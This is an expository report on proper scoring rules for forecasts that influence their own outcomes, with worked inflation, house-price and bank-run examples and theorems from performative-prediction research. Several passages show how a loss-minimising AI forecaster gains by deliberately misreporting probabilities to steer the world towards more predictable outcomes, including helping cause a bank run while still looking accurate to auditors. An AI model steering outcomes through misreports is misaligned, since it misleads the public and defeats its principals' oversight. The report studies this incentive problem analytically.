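# Continuous scoring rules when the forecaster can influence the outcome

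## Forecasts, scores and influence on the outcome

Scoring rules are formulas for grading probabilistic forecasts. A forecaster states how likely each possible outcome is, and once the outcome is known, the formula gives the forecast a score. Meteorologists grade weather models this way, and economists use scoring rules to get people to state their true beliefs. The rules in common use are "proper", which means that a forecaster does best on average by reporting its true belief. This guarantee assumes that the forecast does not affect the outcome.

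Forecasts about people often change what happens. Suppose a statistics office uses an AI system to forecast the coming year's inflation and publishes the forecast each January. Unions and employers read it before they settle wages, and the central bank reads it before it sets interest rates. A high forecast may lead unions to ask for higher wages, so that firms raise their prices faster, but it may also lead the central bank to raise interest rates, so that prices rise more slowly. The inflation that the office measures in December therefore depends partly on the forecast it published in January.

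According to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would set off economic activity that changed the outcome. He concluded that economic theory and statistics alone could not make economic forecasting possible.

The AI system in the example publishes a predictive distribution, which assigns probabilities to the whole range of values that inflation could take, rather than a single figure. Suppose this is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, written N(2, 1²). Under this distribution, inflation has about a two-thirds chance of being between 1% and 3%, and a 5% chance of being above 3.64%.

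### Three proper scores

Let $S(F,y)$ be the loss that a forecaster suffers for publishing the distribution $F$ when the outcome turns out to be $y$. Lower is better, and the forecaster's reward is minus the loss. (Some of the literature uses the opposite sign, including the standard reference, Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*.) If outcomes follow the distribution $G$, the expected loss is the average of $S(F,y)$ over outcomes drawn from $G$, which we can write $S(F,G)$. The score is *proper* if

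$$S(G,G) \le S(F,G) \quad \text{for all } F \text{ and } G,$$

so that no forecast does better on average than the true distribution. It is *strictly proper* if every other forecast does worse.

The simplest strictly proper score for a continuous quantity is the log score,

$$\mathrm{LogS}(F,y) = -\log f(y),$$

where $f$ is the density of the forecast, the height of the bell curve at the value that occurred. Minimising the average log score over a dataset is the same thing as maximum likelihood estimation, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out.

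The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, works with cumulative probabilities instead. Write $F(x)$ for the probability that the forecast gives to values up to $x$. A forecaster who knew the outcome in advance would publish a step function, which is 0 below $y$ and 1 from $y$ upwards. The CRPS measures the squared gap between the two curves:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\big)^2\,dx.$$

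It is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean, and Waghmare and Ziegel describe it as meteorology's most popular score for real-valued quantities. They also give an equivalent form that is easier to compute with. Take the average distance between the outcome and a random draw from the forecast, then subtract half the average distance between two independent draws from the forecast. For a normal forecast with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, this works out to

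$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \sigma\left[z\,(2\Phi(z)-1) + 2\varphi(z) - \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right], \qquad z = \frac{y-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal.

Many forecasters publish only a range. The interval score, which Gneiting and Raftery proposed for this case, grades a central prediction interval from $l$ to $u$ at level $1-\alpha$. Here $l$ and $u$ are the values that the outcome should fall below with probability $\alpha/2$ and $1-\alpha/2$, and a 90% interval has $\alpha = 0.1$. The score is

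$$\mathrm{IS}_\alpha(l,u,y) = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbf{1}\{y<l\} + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbf{1}\{y>u\}.$$

The loss increases with the width of the interval and, if the outcome lands outside, includes a penalty proportional to its distance from the interval. As a score for whole distributions, it is proper but not strictly proper, because two distributions with the same $l$ and $u$ always receive the same loss.

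Now suppose the office published N(2, 1²) and inflation came out at 4%, two standard deviations above the mean. The log score is $\tfrac12\log(2\pi) + \tfrac12 \cdot 2^2 = 2.92$. The CRPS is 1.45, in percentage points. The 90% interval runs from 0.36% to 3.64%, so the outcome missed it by 0.355 points. The interval score adds the width of the interval, 3.29, to 20 times the miss, 7.10, which gives 10.39. The three scores are on different scales, so their sizes are not directly comparable, but we can compare how they grow with the error. If inflation had reached 6%, the log score would have been higher by 6, the CRPS by just under 2 and the interval score by 40. Far from the centre of a normal forecast, the log score grows with the square of the error, while the other two grow linearly.

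This difference can reverse a ranking. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) compares two forecasts of a count that turned out to be 190. The first had a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of about 31, and the second had a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of about 27. The first had the better log score (9.37 against 9.69, where lower is better) because its wider spread left a little more probability at 190. The second had the better weighted interval score (87.8 against 103.9, where lower is again better), which combines interval scores at many levels and approximates the CRPS, because its probability lay closer to 190 overall. Both scores are proper, so the true distribution would have come first on average under either, but propriety does not settle how a score should rank two wrong forecasts. This matters when the forecaster can influence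 the outcome, because the forecast with the lowest expected loss may then be a wrong one.

The choice of score also shapes AI forecasters directly, because engineers use the same formulas as training losses. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, which is to choose the model parameters that minimise the average score over past data, most often the log score or the CRPS. The paper's models forecast wind speeds in the UK, which the forecasts do not affect.

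### Entropy and divergence

One identity explains why proper scores work when the forecaster has no influence, and also where they go wrong when it has some. Waghmare and Ziegel define the *entropy* of a score as the expected loss of a perfectly accurate forecast, $H(G) = S(G,G)$. The *divergence* is whatever a forecast loses on top of that, $d(F,G) = S(F,G) - H(G)$. Rearranged, this is

$$S(F,G) = \underbrace{H(G)}_{\text{entropy of the outcomes}} + \underbrace{d(F,G)}_{\text{divergence of the forecast}}.$$

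Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and divergence measures how far the forecast is from the true distribution. A scoring rule is proper exactly when the divergence is never negative. It is strictly proper if, in addition, the divergence is zero only when the forecast is the true distribution.

For the log score, the entropy is the Shannon entropy of $G$ and the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $F$ from $G$. For the CRPS, the entropy is $\int G(x)(1-G(x))\,dx$ and the divergence is $\int (F(x)-G(x))^2\,dx$. The table below shows the split when the office publishes N(2, 1²) but inflation follows N(3, 1²), so the forecast mean is one point too low.

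| Score | Expected loss | Entropy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | 1.919 | 1.419 | 0.500 |
| CRPS | 0.835 | 0.564 | 0.271 |
| Interval score, 90% | 6.45 | 4.13 | 2.32 |

A forecaster without influence cannot change $G$, so the entropy is the same for every report and only the divergence varies. The forecaster minimises the divergence by reporting the true distribution, or their best estimate of it. The whole argument for honesty under a proper score therefore depends on the report not affecting the entropy.

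People who compare forecasts already know that the entropy term can mislead. Gneiting and Raftery warn against comparing scores across places or seasons, because some weather is easier to predict, and a forecaster in an easy location can score well without being skilful. Weather forecasters cannot make their local weather easier to predict, but a forecaster whose reports affect wages and interest rates may be able to make inflation more predictable.

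The early theory assumed that the forecaster could not influence the outcome. Waghmare and Ziegel credit a 1956 paper by John McCarthy with the first clear statement of propriety as it is now understood. In a letter about that paper, McCarthy (1981) described the problem as how to pay a weatherman so that he gives his actual probabilities. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, quote the 1956 paper's assumption that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event", where the principal is whoever pays for the forecast. This assumption holds for the weatherman but not for the inflation forecast.

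### Forecasts that change the outcome

To drop the assumption, we need to describe how outcomes depend on the forecast. The *response map* $R$ takes a forecast $F$ and returns $R(F)$, the distribution of outcomes if the office publishes $F$. A forecast that influences its own outcome in this way is called *performative*. If $R(F)$ is the same for every $F$, we are back in McCarthy's setting.

Boeken and colleagues write the response map as $P(Y \mid do(F))$. The "do" comes from causal inference and marks an intervention, so the expression means the distribution of outcomes if the office published $F$, whatever its reasons for doing so. Historical averages may differ from this distribution. In years when the office published a high forecast, inflation was probably already building, so the average outcome in those years mixes the effect of the forecast with the effect of the conditions that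 prompted it.

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) assume that the forecaster knows the response map and the principal does not. They have in mind "oracle AI", a proposed safer design in which an AI system makes predictions but does not pursue goals of its own. A proper score looks like a natural objective for such a system, but an AI that predicts stock prices could change whether people buy or sell, and so whether its predictions come true.

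With a response map in place, the expected loss from publishing $F$ becomes

$$S(F,R(F)) = H(R(F)) + d(F,R(F)).$$

Now $F$ appears in both terms. A forecaster can lower the divergence by moving its report towards the outcomes, as before, or by publishing a report that draws the outcomes towards it. It can also lower the entropy by publishing a report that makes the outcomes more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use "learning" for fitting the world as it is, and "steering" for pushing it towards a state in which the loss is smaller.

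Three kinds of forecast are worth telling apart here. A *fixed point* is a forecast that equals the outcome distribution it brings about:

$$F = R(F).$$

It is accurate once made, so Boeken and colleagues take it as their definition of a correct forecast. A *performatively optimal* forecast minimises $S(F,R(F))$, the expected loss when the forecast's own influence counts. A *performatively stable* forecast $F$ has the lowest expected loss against the outcomes it has already brought about, so $S(F',R(F))$ is no lower than $S(F,R(F))$ for any alternative $F'$. When the forecaster considers a different report, the outcomes change under the definition of optimality but stay fixed under the definition of stability.

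A small response map for inflation shows all three. The AI system can report only normal distributions, with a mean $\mu$ above zero and a standard deviation $\sigma$ of its choice, and receives a log score. In this example, with numbers invented for easy arithmetic, wages partly follow the published mean, so inflation averages $1 + \mu/2$ percent. Higher published figures also make inflation more erratic, with a standard deviation of $\mu/2$ points. Three possible forecasts lead to the following results, with rounded figures.

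| Published forecast | Outcomes that follow | Entropy | Divergence | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(2, 1²) | N(2, 1²) | 1.419 | 0 | 1.419 |
| N(1, 0.71²) | N(1.5, 0.5²) | 0.726 | 0.347 | 1.072 |
| N(1.5, 0.5²) | N(1.75, 0.75²) | 1.131 | 0.345 | 1.476 |

The forecast in the top row is the fixed point. A published mean of 2% leads to average inflation of $1 + 2/2 = 2$ percent with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, which matches the forecast.

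The performatively optimal forecast is N(1, 0.71²). For any published mean $\mu$, the best variance to report is the average squared error around that mean, which is $(\mu/2)^2 + (1-\mu/2)^2 = \mu^2/2 - \mu + 1$. The expected log score is 1.419 plus half the logarithm of this quantity, which is smallest at $\mu = 1$, where it equals one half. So a forecaster that minimises its expected loss publishes a mean of 1% while knowing that inflation will average 1.5%. Compared with the accurate report, the lower published mean makes inflation less variable and reduces its entropy by 0.693. The forecast's inaccuracy adds 0.347 in divergence, but the expected loss is still lower than for the accurate report. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for forecasts over finitely many outcomes, every strictly proper score has response maps under which the accurate forecast is not optimal.

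The optimal forecast is not stable, though. If the office publishes N(1, 0.71²), inflation follows N(1.5, 0.5²), and the report that would score best against those outcomes is N(1.5, 0.5²). But if the office publishes that instead, the outcomes shift again, and the loss is higher than for either of the other two forecasts. With this map, further corrections of the same kind converge to N(2, 1²), but in general such a sequence need not converge.

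N(2, 1²) is both stable and accurate. If the outcomes stay at $R(F)$ and the score is strictly proper, the only best reply is to report $R(F)$, so a forecast is stable if and only if it is a fixed point. The argument assumes that the forecaster can report $R(F)$. A machine-learning model with a limited range of forecasts may be stable without being accurate, because nothing else within its range fits better. The interval score also weakens the link between stability and accuracy, because stability under it requires only that the two reported endpoints be correct for the outcomes that follow.

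There may also be more than one fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers see the prediction and then decide whether to withdraw their money. Under their response map, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each turn out to be accurate. The bank's depositors would presumably prefer the 10% forecast, but accuracy alone gives no reason to choose it over the others.

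The terms "performatively optimal" and "performatively stable" come from machine learning. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) brought the subject into that field by letting the distribution of the data depend on the model in use, whereas the standard theory treats it as fixed. The paper also recast retraining, which engineers routinely do when their data drift, as a search for a stable model.

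Their own example is a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast. With convenient values for their constants, the chance of heads is 70% plus a tenth of the forecast's distance above 50%, and the forecaster's loss is the squared error. The stable forecast, which equals the true chance it produces, is about 72.2%. The optimal forecast is 75%, which makes the true chance 72.5%. The forecaster gains by overstating the chance of heads because the higher forecast makes the coin a little more predictable, whereas in the inflation example it gained by publishing a figure that was too low.

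## Why a proper score stops rewarding honesty

In both the inflation example and the coin example, the forecaster scores best by giving up some accuracy to make the outcome more predictable. The same tradeoff improves the score under almost any response map, because a small misreport near a fixed point reduces accuracy very little. Simple arithmetic shows this for a yes/no question.

### A yes/no forecast with influence

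Suppose the statistics office also publishes the probability $p$ that inflation will end the year above 2%. Unions react to the published figure, so every 10 percentage points added to the forecast add 3 points to the true probability, which is

$$R(p) = 0.42 + 0.3p.$$

The fixed point is 0.6, because a forecast of 60% leads to a true probability of 0.42 + 0.18 = 0.6. An honest forecaster would publish this figure.

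The office grades its AI system with the Brier score, a strictly proper score for yes/no questions. The loss is $(p-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the true probability is $q$, the expected loss splits, as Boeken and colleagues write it, into

$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The squared gap is the divergence. The other term is the entropy, which peaks at 0.25 when the event has a probability of 0.5 and falls to zero when the outcome is certain.

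If the system reports 0.6, its divergence is zero and its expected loss is the entropy, 0.24. If it reports 0.61, the true probability rises to 0.603. The report is then off by 0.007, which adds 0.000049 of divergence, but the entropy falls by 0.000609, about twelve times as much. This small step away from the truth lowers the expected loss because divergence grows with the square of the error, while entropy falls roughly in proportion to the step.

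The system gains by moving further until the extra divergence cancels the extra predictability. With $q = R(p)$, the expected loss is $0.4p^2 - 0.54p + 0.42$, which is lowest at $p = 0.675$. The true probability is then 0.6225, so the forecast is more than five points too high. The system's expected loss falls only from 0.24 to 0.23775, about 1%. A forecaster that minimises its loss will take even this small gain, although it gives the public a noticeably worse forecast.

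The table below keeps the fixed point at 0.6 and varies the slope, which is the change in the true probability per unit change in the forecast.

| Slope | Best report | True probability that follows | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.5813 | 0.6056 | 0.2394 |
| 0 | 0.6000 | 0.6000 | 0.2400 |
| 0.1 | 0.6125 | 0.6013 | 0.2399 |
| 0.3 | 0.6750 | 0.6225 | 0.2378 |
| 0.4 | 0.8000 | 0.6800 | 0.2320 |
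| 0.5 | 1.0000 | 0.8000 | 0.2000 |

With a negative slope, a high forecast makes the event less likely, perhaps because the central bank reacts to it. The system then reports too low a figure, again to push the true probability away from 50%. With a slope of 0.5, it reports certainty about an event that has an 80% chance. The log score would never reward reporting certainty here, because its loss is infinite if the event doesn't happen, but it does reward milder exaggeration. With a slope of 0.3, the best report under the log score is about 0.666, and the true probability is about 0.620.

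### The condition for the best report

The same reasoning works for other scores. Gneiting and Raftery showed that every strictly proper score has an entropy curve $H$ shaped like an arch, and that the expected loss from reporting $p$ lies on the straight line that touches the arch at $p$:

$$S(p,q) = H(p) + H'(p)(q-p).$$

If we put $R(p)$ in place of $q$, differentiate and set the result to zero, we get a condition for the best report, provided it lies strictly between 0 and 1:

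$$p - R(p) = R'(p)\,\frac{H'(p)}{H''(p)}.$$

The left side is the inaccuracy of the report. On the right, $R'$ is the forecaster's influence, $H'$ is the rate at which the entropy changes, and $H''$ is the entropy's curvature, which determines the penalty for a small error. For the Brier score, the ratio $H'/H''$ is $p - \tfrac12$. In the example, the right side is 0.3 × 0.175 = 0.0525, which is how far the report of 0.675 exceeds the truth.

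Oesterheld and colleagues derive the condition for any finite number of outcomes, using gradients and matrices instead of single derivatives. At a fixed point the left-hand side is zero, so a fixed point can be the best report only if the right-hand side is zero too. On a yes/no question, that happens only if the forecaster has no influence at that exact point or the point is at the top of the arch. This explains their Theorem 2, which assumes that the response map is drawn at random from a distribution over smooth maps, under mild conditions on that distribution. The probability that any interior report is both optimal and a fixed point is then zero. The theorem does not cover forecasts that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0, and it does not quantify the inaccuracy, which may be very small.

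The condition also means that scores statisticians treat as interchangeable can reward different reports when the forecaster has influence. Waghmare and Ziegel count two scores as equivalent if they differ only by a term that depends on the outcome, since a forecaster without influence cannot change that term. The Brier loss $(p-y)^2$ equals $p^2 - 2py + y$ on a yes/no question, so dropping the final $y$ gives an equivalent score. But the $y$ term penalizes a forecaster for making the event more likely. In the inflation example, dropping it raises the best report from 0.675 to 1 and the true probability to 0.72.

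### A single fixed point is no safeguard

Asking only questions that have one accurate answer does not solve the problem in general. Proposition 1 in Oesterheld and colleagues' paper shows that, for any strictly proper score and any fixed point that gives every outcome some probability, there is a response map that has this point as its only fixed point but gives some other report a lower expected loss. This happens even though, under that map, the outcome distribution always moves less than the forecast does. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already found that strictly proper scores fail in a more specific yes/no model, and proposed a simple class of scores that avoids the problem.

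The construction starts from a world in which every forecast comes true exactly. Every report is then accurate, and the forecaster picks one with low entropy. The construction then weakens the influence very slightly, so that outcomes fall a little short of every forecast except the chosen fixed point. This barely changes the expected loss of the low-entropy report, which is still lower than that of the fixed point.

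With a slope of 0.9 in the inflation example, the only fixed point is still 0.6, where the expected Brier loss is 0.24. But if the system reports 1, the true probability is 0.96 and the expected loss is 0.04. Anyone who checked the system's record would find its forecasts off by only four points and might conclude that it was reporting honestly, even though it had raised the chance of high inflation from 60% to 96%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for slopes close enough to 1, the best report can be almost at the opposite end of the scale from the only fixed point.

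### The pull towards predictable outcomes

When there are several fixed points, the forecaster also has to choose between them. In the bank-run example, where forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate, the response map is

$$R(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

At a fixed point, the expected penalty is just the entropy, which under the Brier score is 0.09 at 10% and 90% and 0.24 at 60%. The forecaster therefore avoids 60% but is indifferent between a 10% and a 90% chance of a run. More generally, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if a fixed point is a weighted average of other fixed points, at least one of those others does better under any strictly proper score. On a yes/no question, the highest or the lowest fixed point therefore always scores best.

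The tie between 10% and 90% disappears once the forecaster may also give inaccurate forecasts. Under the Brier score, its best report is 100%, which makes the probability of a run 94.6% and the expected loss 0.054. Its best low report is about 3%, with an expected loss of 0.078. Under the log score, its best report is about 97%, which makes the true probability about 94%. Either score would therefore lead the newspaper's AI to predict a run with near certainty and so help to cause it, even though a forecast of 10% would have been accurate.

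*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains why such a preference would be dangerous in a capable AI predictor. Highly predictable worlds are not generally good ones, and a system that seeks them is steering towards something nobody asked for. People might refuse to act on a forecast of disaster, but this would only give the system a reason to look for predictable futures that seem good to whoever reads the forecast. People may also bring about an outcome that looks bad to everyone if going along with it is rational for each of them. In a bank run, for example, a depositor who reads that a run is coming does well to withdraw early.

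The relevant entropy depends on the score and need not treat outcomes evenly. The Brier and log scores treat "yes" and "no" alike, so they favour whichever fixed point is more certain, while other strictly proper scores favour one particular answer.

### Limits on the inaccuracy

If the forecaster's influence is weak, the best report cannot be far wrong. Theorem 3 in Oesterheld and colleagues' paper turns the condition for the best report into a limit on its inaccuracy:

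$$\|p - R(p)\| \le \frac{\|DR(p)\|\,\|\nabla H(p)\|}{\gamma_p}.$$

Here $p$ and $R(p)$ are lists of outcome probabilities, and $\|p-R(p)\|$ is the straight-line distance between them. The influence, $\|DR(p)\|$, is the largest factor by which a small change in the forecast can be magnified in the outcome probabilities. The steepness of the entropy at $p$, $\|\nabla H(p)\|$, measures how much the forecaster can gain by shifting those probabilities in the best direction. The quantity $\gamma_p$ is the curvature of the entropy in the direction where it curves least, so it measures the penalty for errors in the direction where the penalty is smallest.

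For yes/no questions, the inaccuracy in the probability $p$ is at most half the slope under the Brier score and at most about 0.22 times the slope under the log score. With a slope of 0.3, the worst cases are therefore 15 percentage points under the Brier score and just under 7 under the log score.

Theorem 4 shows that if the influence never exceeds some $L$ below 1, there is only one fixed point, and the distance from it to the best report is at most the report's inaccuracy divided by $1-L$. In the inflation example, this bound is 0.0525/0.7 = 0.075, which is exactly the distance from 0.675 to 0.6. With the slope of 0.9, an inaccuracy of 0.04 gives a bound of 0.4, which again equals the actual distance. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the machine-learning literature, describes a similar result for models in general, namely that under certain assumptions a stable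 model is close to the optimal one.

### Why two outcomes are easier than three

The principal usually cannot reduce the forecaster's influence but can choose the score. The limit in Theorem 3 suggests looking for an entropy whose steepness is always small compared with its curvature. For yes/no questions such scores exist, and Theorem 5 uses an exponential one. Written as a loss, it is

$$S(p,y) = e^{Kp}\left(p - y - \tfrac{1}{K}\right),$$

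for some positive constant $K$. The ratio $H'/H''$ is now $1/K$ at every $p$, so the inaccuracy of an interior report is the slope divided by $K$. With a slope of 0.3 and $K = 30$, the system reports 0.614 and the true probability is 0.604. A larger $K$ brings the two as close together as the principal likes. The forecaster still prefers higher fixed points to lower ones, however. In the bank-run example, this score would favour the 90% forecast over the 10% one.

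It also makes the stakes very uneven. With $K = 30$, overstating the probability by one percentage point lowers the expected score about 26 billion times as much when the true probability is 90% as when it is 10%. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a human expert might have to receive millions of dollars for precision near two-thirds and a few cents for precision near one-half. An AI system trained on such a score might learn to forecast well only where the stakes are high.

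Theorem 6 shows that every score with a tight guarantee has this defect. The proof considers worlds in which the true probability falls steeply as the forecast rises. To keep the best report accurate in all of them, the steepness of the entropy must grow by at least a fixed proportion over each short stretch of the scale. A tighter guarantee makes these stretches shorter, so the growth compounds more times. Suppose the true probability can move one for one with the forecast, and the principal tolerates an error of 0.01. Then, for true probabilities between 25% and 75%, the same small misreport must lower the expected score at least 7 times as much at some points as at others. For an error of 0.001, the factor is more than $10^{20}$.

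With three outcomes, even an extremely uneven score is not enough to ensure honesty. Suppose the office forecasts whether inflation will be low, moderate or high. Each forecast is a point in a triangle, and forecasts with equal entropy form curves, like contour lines on a map. On a yes/no question, the office can only move its report up or down the entropy arch, but in the triangle it can also move the report along a contour without changing its entropy.

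For a sideways move, the ratio of steepness to curvature equals the radius of the contour's bend. Keeping this ratio small everywhere would require contours that bend tightly everywhere. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this is impossible, because some contour must pass around a circle in the middle of the triangle and has a stretch that bends only gently. They build a response map in which shifting a forecast sideways along this stretch moves the outcomes towards lower entropy. The sideways error lowers the forecaster's expected score only slightly, and the more predictable outcomes make up for the loss.

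Theorem 7 follows. With three outcomes and any cap on influence above zero, there is some amount of error that no strictly proper score can rule out. The error guaranteed by the proof is small, about 0.013 times the cap when influence is weak, so a cap of 0.3 gives a little under 0.004. The proof also tailors the response map to the score, so a principal who knows roughly how people will react may be able to reduce the error.

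### Continuous outcomes

Theorem 7 covers finitely many outcomes, while inflation can take any value in a range. The result still extends to the CRPS. Suppose inflation is always exactly 1%, 2% or 3%, with probabilities that depend on the forecast. The CRPS is strictly proper for forecasts that put all their probability on these three points, since their means are finite. It therefore acts as a strictly proper score for three outcomes, and by the theorem there is a response map under which it stops rewarding honest forecasts.

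The system could still publish a smooth distribution. To rule this out, suppose that people react only to the three-point distribution nearest to the published one, as measured by the CRPS divergence. If the system publishes that three-point distribution instead, the outcomes stay the same and the forecast moves closer to them, so a smooth forecast is never the best report.

The log score needs a different construction, because a distribution on three exact points has no density. We can replace the points with three bins of equal width, with inflation spread evenly within each bin. The log score then equals the three-outcome log score plus a constant, and Theorem 7 applies as long as people react only to the bin probabilities. The theorem requires a strictly proper score, so it does not cover the interval score.

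These worlds are artificial. They rule out a guarantee that holds for every response map with limited influence, but leave open how the scores behave when, for example, the forecast and the outcome's distribution are both normal.

Boeken and colleagues prove an impossibility result for any kind of outcome, including continuous ones, but they don't limit how sharply people can react to a change in the forecast. In their setting, the forecaster says what would happen under each of several actions, and the forecast then influences which action people take. Suppose every accurate forecast leads to an action whose result is hard to predict, while some inaccurate forecast leads to an action whose result is easier to predict. If the inaccurate forecast scores better than the accurate ones, the forecaster gains by misreporting. Such reactions may be rare in practice, since they require people to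 respond very differently to forecasts that are almost the same.

### Inaccuracy in simulated worlds

Oesterheld and colleagues also ran simulations to estimate how large the errors typically are. For yes/no questions, they used linear response maps with slopes between 0 and 1. For slopes up to 0.5, under both the Brier and the log score, some fixed point has the full error that Theorems 3 and 4 allow. Above 0.5, the largest inaccuracy falls again because the outcomes follow the forecast more closely and the report cannot go beyond 0 or 1.

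A simulation with five possible outcomes used 1,000 random worlds and graded forecasts with the Brier score. Each world had five randomly drawn outcome distributions, and declaring an outcome certain led to the distribution assigned to it. A less confident forecast led to a mixture of the five, weighted by the probabilities in the forecast. The simulation was left with 948 runs after 52 were stopped for not finishing within two minutes.

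| Distance from the best report | Mean | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the outcome distribution it produces | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.076 | 0.138 |
| To the fixed point | 0.152 | 0.044 | 0.092 | 0.210 |

Moving seven percentage points of probability from one outcome to another produces an inaccuracy of about 0.100. Errors tended to be larger when influence was stronger, but the correlation was only 0.31. The correlation was somewhat higher, at 0.41, between the error and the fixed point's distance from equal probabilities for all five outcomes. This second pattern fits the condition for the best report, since the Brier entropy is flat at equal probabilities and gets steeper further out.

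The averages depend heavily on how the simulation generates its worlds. The paper's regression lines imply an average influence of about 0.56, so in the most responsive direction the outcomes move by more than half as much as the forecast. That would be a lot of influence for most published forecasts. Linear maps also leave out thresholds and tipping points. Apart from special cases, they have a single fixed point, so a situation like the bank run cannot arise. The simulations show that sizeable errors are common when a forecaster has this much influence, but they do not establish how large the errors would be for a real inflation forecast.

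They also assume that the forecaster considers its own influence when it chooses a report. Without that assumption, the incentive to misreport can disappear. Oesterheld and colleagues show that forecasts can end up at or near a fixed point under training methods that hold the outcomes fixed and in prediction markets made up of small traders.

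## Log score, CRPS and interval score compared

Every strictly proper score can reward a false report in artificial examples, but in more ordinary settings the log score, CRPS and interval score can differ in how large a misreport they reward. If the forecast and the outcome both follow normal distributions, the best report under each score can be calculated exactly. The comparison below was derived for this report and is not a published result.

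The closest published analysis is *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021). It covers location-scale families, in which the outcome's distribution is a shifted and stretched copy of a fixed distribution, and the shift and stretch depend linearly on the forecast. All the examples with normal outcomes below belong to this class. The forecasts in the paper are mostly single numbers, scored by squared or absolute error, whereas the forecaster here reports a whole distribution.

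Suppose that the statistics office also forecasts a house-price index that usually stands near 100. It publishes N(m, s²), and the index then follows N(μ, σ²), where μ and σ may depend on what the office published. The expected log score is

$$\tfrac12\log(2\pi) + \log s + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu-m)^2}{2s^2}.$$

If the published mean is correct, the expected CRPS is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2} - \frac{s}{\sqrt{\pi}},$$

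and the expected interval score is

$$2zs + \frac{4}{\alpha}\Big[\sigma\,\varphi\big(\tfrac{zs}{\sigma}\big) - zs\,\big(1-\Phi\big(\tfrac{zs}{\sigma}\big)\big)\Big],$$

where the interval runs from $m - zs$ to $m + zs$. For a 90% interval, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $z = 1.645$.

Setting $s = \sigma$ gives the entropies.

| Score | Entropy | Value at σ = 10 | Value at σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | log σ + 1.419 | 3.72 | 3.03 |
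| CRPS | 0.564σ | 5.64 | 2.82 |
| Interval score, 90% | 4φ(z)σ/α = 4.13σ | 41.3 | 20.6 |

All three depend on σ and none depends on μ. A forecaster can therefore lower the entropy only by making the index less variable.

### When the forecast moves only the mean

Suppose that buyers partly follow the published mean m, so that the index is distributed as N(50 + 0.5m, 10²). The fixed point is m = 100. The standard deviation stays at 10 whatever the office publishes, so the entropy does not change. Only the divergence varies, and it is zero at N(100, 10²), so all three scores reward the accurate report. This holds for any response of the mean that has a fixed point, however strong the response is.

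The result depends on a symmetry: if the forecast and the outcome both rise by the same amount, none of the three scores changes. *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (Song, Rolandi and colleagues, 2026) describes a setting where this symmetry is a weakness. A market pays landowners for carbon stored in soil and uses CRPS to score sensors on how well they predict one another's readings. A landowner can raise the readings by drying the soil. If they all rise by the same amount, the scores stay the same, and no payment rule of the kind the paper studies can deter the landowner.

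An influential forecaster has similar freedom. If the index always followed the published mean exactly, every mean would be accurate and earn the same expected score, so the score would give the office's AI system no reason to prefer publishing 80 or 120.

### When the mean also changes the spread

Now suppose that higher published prices attract speculators, who make the index more erratic, so that it follows N(50 + 0.5m, (0.1m)²). The fixed point is still N(100, 10²), but publishing a lower mean now reduces the spread.

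Under the log score, the best spread to report for a given m satisfies $s^2 = \sigma^2 + (\mu-m)^2$. The expected loss is then a constant plus $\log s$, so the forecaster minimises $\sigma^2 + (\mu-m)^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\mu - m = \frac{\sigma\sigma'}{1-b},$$

where $\sigma'$ is the change in the true spread per unit change in the published mean, and $b$ is the change in the true mean. Here the equation becomes 50 − 0.5m = 0.02m, so m = 96.2.

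The best reports under the other two scores are almost identical.

| Score | Published forecast | Index that follows | Error in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | N(96.2, 9.8²) | N(98.1, 9.6²) | 1.92 |
| CRPS | N(96.2, 9.8²) | N(98.1, 9.6²) | 1.91 |
| Interval score, 90% | N(96.1, 9.8²) | N(98.0, 9.6²) | 1.97 |

The formula, evaluated at the fixed point, gives 10 × 0.1/0.5 = 2.

This agreement comes from a property of the normal distribution. Suppose that the published mean is wrong by a small amount δ. The average squared error rises by δ², just as it would if the outcomes had become slightly more spread out. For normal outcomes, the same equivalence holds for any loss that does not change when forecast and outcome shift together, and the matching increase in σ is about δ²/(2σ). Whatever the score, the forecaster therefore minimises approximately

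$$\sigma(m) + \frac{(\mu-m)^2}{2\sigma},$$

which leads back to the formula above. When influence is weak, switching between these scores does nothing to reduce this kind of misreporting.

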